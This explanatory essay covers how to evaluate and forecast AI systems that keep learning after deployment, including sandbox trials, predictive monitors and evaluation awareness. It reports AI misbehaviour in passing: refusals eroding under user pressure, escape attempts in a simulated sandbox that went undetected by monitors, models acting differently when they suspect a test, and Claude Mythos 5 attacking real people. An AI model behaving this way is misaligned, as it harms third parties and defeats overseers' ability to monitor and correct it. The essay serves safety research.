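Two medical practices could start with identical assistants and have different ones six months later, partly because an assistant influences what it learns from. If kind replies lead patients to write more about their feelings, the assistant gets more experience in responding kindly. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a medical system could lose its ability to reason about privacy this way without anyone intending it. They also cite an odd side effect in an OpenAI model, which began to mention goblins more often after the company rewarded a "nerdy" personality.

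The proposal has two goals. The first is to map the profiles a system can reach, how often ordinary use leads to bad ones, and how easily an attacker could steer the system to them. The second is to forecast how a particular copy will change next. The map is more useful against accidental changes, while forecasting is more useful against an attacker, who might gradually weaken a model's refusals with a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions.

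### Small changes that add up

It would be simpler to test every update and reject any that makes the model noticeably worse, but small declines could add up. Suppose a company updates its model every five hours and lets each update lower a safety score by up to 0.1 point. Over 30 days, it would release 144 updates, which could all pass while lowering the score by a total of 14.4 points.

| Updates | Time | Score | Change from previous version | Change from assessed version |
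|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 98.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 hours | 97.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 20 | about 4 days | 96.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| 144 | 30 days | 83.6 | −0.1 | −14.4 |

If the company also limited the total fall to two points, it would have to stop after 20 updates.

This is the worst case, in which every change goes the same way. If each update were as likely to raise the score by 0.1 as to lower it, the typical total change after 144 updates would be only about 1.2 points. But learning from users may well push the score in one direction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request. Most who object are security professionals or annoyed programmers with a legitimate purpose. A model that learns from their satisfaction will come to treat an objection as a reason to comply, and will refuse a little less each month.

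Large changes are also easier to measure. A tester would have to send each version roughly 160,000 randomly chosen requests to tell a score of 98% from 97.9%, but only about 580 to tell 98% from 96%. A company that tests each update with a few hundred requests could not enforce its limit of 0.1 percentage points.

A total limit still covers only what the score measures, and it shows that a model has changed too much but not in what direction. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to identify the direction earlier.

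### How the sandbox works

In the proposed "trajectory elicitation sandbox", evaluators run many copies of a system through long periods of simulated use. For example, they might run 200 copies of the medical assistant for 50 simulated days each. They can write the patients' messages themselves to test particular conditions or attacks, have other models play patients who react to the replies, or let the assistant choose its own next task. After each exchange, the copy receives feedback from a fixed rule, a simulated patient or its own reflection, and learns from it as it would in real use.

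Every ten days, the evaluators pause each copy's learning so that it doesn't learn from the tests, then test its capabilities and propensities. They record the profile, switch learning back on, and let the copy continue from where it stopped. This gives a series of profiles for each of 200 copies, instead of the single profile an ordinary assessment gives.

If six copies become careless with private information, the estimated risk is 3%. If none do, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 practices in 10,000. These figures assume the simulated patients resemble real ones.

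The tests during each pause can't be too short, because an agent may take a while to act on what it has absorbed. *OpenART* (2026) reports a median gap of 37 actions in runs where an agent read altered material and later did something unsafe. Checking whether the agent refuses isn't enough either. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), several models refused a malicious request in words but later started on it, often with harmless-looking steps such as inspecting files.

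### Training a monitor to forecast

Evaluators would then use the sandbox data to train a predictive monitor, a separate program that forecasts a system's profile. Each training example consists of a copy's state at one moment, the interactions that followed, and the profile measured afterwards. With measurements on days 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, each copy provides 15 pairs of an earlier and a later measurement, so 200 copies provide 3,000 examples. Examples from the same copy overlap, so they contain less information than 3,000 separate runs would.

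After release, the monitor might estimate a 20% chance that one practice's assistant will score below 90 for privacy within ten days. Pacchiardi and colleagues want such estimates to be calibrated, meaning that about one in five assistants with a 20% estimate falls below 90. The monitor should also report when a copy is becoming hard to predict or seems to be under attack. Longer forecasts are harder because the monitor has to predict how the assistant's own replies will change the messages it receives. It would also need access to each practice's notes and messages, which is itself a privacy problem.

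Something like this already exists for learning within a single conversation. Eric Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context. After one flipped label in the earlier film-review example, the formula similarly predicts that a second would probably reverse the language model's answers, so a monitor could intervene before it arrives.

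### Trials so far

Nobody seems to have tested the whole proposal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the pause-and-measure step. The researchers collected 57 long coding-agent sessions donated by the people who ran them. At various points in a session, they copied the conversation so far, asked the copy an unrelated question, recorded the answer and discarded the copy, so that no question could influence a later one. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

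A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. The measure of drift was

drift = average score after filler − average score after real work

In one example, a model that had read the filler said it had no favourite programming language, but after hours of debugging it chose Python. When the researchers tried one session with 23 models, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. The change often came early and then persisted instead of growing steadily. A tester who compared each point only with the one before would have missed most of it, but could still have seen it by comparing each point with the filler. A short reminder of how an assistant should answer restored the usual manner, though control tests suggest that other interruptions may have a similar effect.

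A favourite programming language is harmless, and shuffled or unrelated sessions caused about as much drift as the real one. The study therefore shows that real work in the context can change a model's manner, but not that a particular history leads to a particular result. Al-Tawaha and colleagues came closer to a safety trial in their office simulations because they tested saved copies of an assistant's memory at regular intervals, but neither study included a forecast.

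Other researchers have built parts that a full trial could use. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) covers capabilities. It tests systems on a series of related problems while they learn, and rewards those that improve. *DriftGuard* (2026) measures how a stored memory changes an agent's next action and the eventual outcome.

A simulation in *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) suggests that monitors should adjust as conditions change. The researchers calibrated three monitors in a stable environment, then made the agent's sources and tools less reliable and its tasks harder. The remaining risk was 0.104 with a monitor that checked only final answers, 0.013 with one that checked the whole run, and 0.006 with one that also tracked these changes. However, the data were artificial, and the environment changed rather than the agent.

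### Two obstacles to prediction

Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why this proposal might fail. First, a learning system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until prediction is impossible. Suppose each exchange doubles the difference between two copies. A difference of one part in a million then exceeds the whole scale after 20 exchanges, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ten exchanges. Weather forecasters have this problem even though they understand the physics well. In an agent with memory, one differently worded note might change which notes it retrieves next, and therefore what it does and writes afterwards.

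The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Take an agent that handles each refund request by copying the majority decision from its last five cases. It will grant every later request if it starts with three or more refunds among the five, and refuse every one if it starts with two or fewer. Evaluators who only started it with two or fewer would conclude that it never gives refunds, however many copies they ran. If the record held two refunds, a fraudster who could get one more into it would change the agent's behaviour permanently.

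In both cases, a single experiment can show that the problem exists, but no finite number of experiments can rule it out. Random variation may free a system from a weak attractor, but it doesn't necessarily help, because users can also strengthen an attractor by rewarding the behaviour that goes with it.

Chaos would probably harm forecasting more than mapping. Climate scientists can estimate how many wet days a region gets in a typical year without knowing whether it will rain on a given date. Likewise, testers might find in a sandbox that 3% of assistants become careless, even if nobody can tell which ones. That could be enough to decide whether to release the assistant, though it would be of little use to a particular practice. The results from *ContextEcho* are mildly encouraging, because drift that appears early and then persists looks more like settling into a new pattern than like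 chaos. But they concern a model's manner within a session and may not apply to an agent that learns for months.

### Designing systems that evaluators can predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody knows how common these obstacles are. They recommend testing today's agents first, which already learn through context and notes, and using the results to design more predictable agents.

One option is a contractive update rule, which shrinks the differences between copies of a system. Suppose a system's new state is the average of its old state and its latest lesson. Two copies that start far apart but then have the same experiences will be almost identical after ten updates. However, a lesson learned ten updates earlier will count for less than 0.1% of the current state. A rule that gave each new lesson less weight would preserve more of the old ones, but it would also take longer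 to erase a bad start. So developers may have to give up some learning to make systems more predictable.

Choosing a system's goals involves a similar trade-off. A system that seeks novelty will explore more of what it could become but may be more sensitive to small differences, while one that avoids surprises will be steadier but may get stuck in a bad pattern.

Developers could also stop a system from accumulating experience once forecasts are no longer reliable. If forecasts hold for 20 sessions, for example, the system could return to its assessed state after 20. An automatic cut-out could pause or reverse learning when a monitor's predictions start to fail. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the research group Aether, favours memories that people can read, edit and roll back, which would make such a cut-out easier to build. It also suggests letting the changed model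 write an answer until its choices diverge too far from those of the released version. The released version would then take over. This would apply a limit on total divergence to every answer, not just to every update.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is voluntary. A company that expects customers to prefer a fast-learning product has a reason not to do it.

### Objections

Some critics might say that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, and that their proposal would provide them. That is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker one to rely on its results, because no experiment can prove that these obstacles are absent. Even a long series of successful forecasts would leave some doubt about rare cases and determined attackers.

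Another objection is that testing agents fully before release is already impossible, because users can build new software, called a harness, around a model. But these agents also learn from their context, so studying how they change is part of the same work. Including them does make the task much bigger. Testing ten harnesses, each with 200 simulated histories, takes 2,000 long runs.

A third objection is that existing filters and monitors are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that a system may develop abilities or habits that its filters miss or catch too late. Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support this answer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*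 (2026) that 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts in the least protected simulated sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor saw its actions but not its reasoning. These were differences between versions, but a model that keeps learning could change in a similar way after release.

Current assessments already include retraining and attacks, but Pacchiardi and colleagues say that current practice ignores information about how a system is actually used. The mapping they propose seems to differ mostly in degree, since several experiments on agents with memory already let a system gather experience before testing it. Their proposal to forecast individual copies is newer.

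Researchers who study simpler learning systems can test everything after each step. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They are right when each user has a separate copy, but a company like Cursor, which updates one model for all its customers, can run a fixed set of safety tests on every version and compare the results with those of the version that was assessed.

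### When safety training no longer comes last

At present, a developer teaches a model to behave safely near the end of its training, then tests it and freezes it. After that, the model learns little that could overwrite the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release removes it, because what the model learns from its users would then come after the safety training.

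The change makes testing harder too. Automated tools can now put a model through thousands of scenarios, and the findings apply to every copy. For an agent with months of memories, a company would have three options. It could build artificial memories, which are expensive and may lack the chains of cause and effect in real ones. It could test copies at intervals while customers use them, which takes a lot of resources. Or it could test the agent without memories and hope the results still apply once it has them. The series expresses cautious optimism about the last option if the memories are text and there is a limit to how far the agent can move from the tested version.

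A developer could also restore the advantage by adding some safety training before each new release, for example every day. But Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given in 2025, that the reinforcement learning used to align a model is too large and expensive to repeat constantly. Regular safety training could still work if a small amount is enough, though it would suit a company with one central model much better than one with a million separately learning copies. The added training could also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it, as happened when Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned models.

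Chan suggests a different solution, based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web. In this picture, people easily revise beliefs at the edge but hold on to those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. A model that protected its basic values in the same way could learn new facts without losing those values, so it would matter less which training came last. Chan leaves open how to build such a model and how to ensure that the values at its centre are the right ones.

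### The cost of repeated testing

Chan also argues that current safety tests are too expensive to run continually. In one of the talk's scenarios, each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model that updates every minute, for a total of 720,000 updates a day. Testing each update with even 580 requests, enough to detect a two-point fall in one score, would require about 418 million requests a day. In another scenario, half of all adults have a personal assistant that learns about their lives.

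Small classifiers that read a model's internal activity might help, because they can work about as well as a language model that reads the model's answers, with a fraction of the computation. Testers can also check that behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, which doesn't require an updated list of correct answers. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and that they are probably not enough on their own.

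Chan warns that a model could learn to pass the tests themselves even when the feedback is indirect, and more money would not prevent this.

### Checking the mechanism instead of the answers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests looking inside the model. It compares current assessments to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds its own engine. Repeating the test would help, but a mechanic could also check whether the brakes are still connected. The equivalent for a language model would be to identify the internal features that produce refusals and check that they survive each update.

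If researchers had found 50 such features, they could check all 50 after every update instead of sampling from an endless range of possible requests. They might then see a mechanism weaken before the model's behaviour changes. The early warning that OpenAI's researchers got from the "toxic persona" feature offers some support for this.

But researchers don't yet have good methods for following a feature as a model learns. Most existing methods describe a fixed model, but a feature may change its role or stop mattering over time. The internal direction linked to misalignment already differs between some models. A model could also keep its whole refusal mechanism but use it less often because it has learned to classify fewer requests as harmful. For now, internal checks are more useful as a warning that a model needs retesting than as proof that it is still safe.

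### Models that suspect a test

Repeated tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way in them as in ordinary use. AISI's December 2026 report found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to 凤凰网.

Anthropic searched its models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changed behaviour, or even whether it made behaviour better or worse.

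In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

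Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). With a system that keeps learning, this uncertainty would apply to the test results after every update. A safety score could stay at 98 for 144 updates because the model had not changed, or because it had become better at recognising the test while its behaviour elsewhere got worse. In the second case, a monitor trained on those scores would learn to predict only how the model behaves in tests.

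Evaluators could measure awareness along with the profile at each pause, and be suspicious of a stable score if awareness was rising. They could also test copies of real sessions, as Ding and colleagues did, since a real history should be harder to recognise as a test than an invented one. Even then, the question itself can reveal the test. In *ContextEcho*, each question began by telling the model to set its coding task aside for something brief and unrelated.
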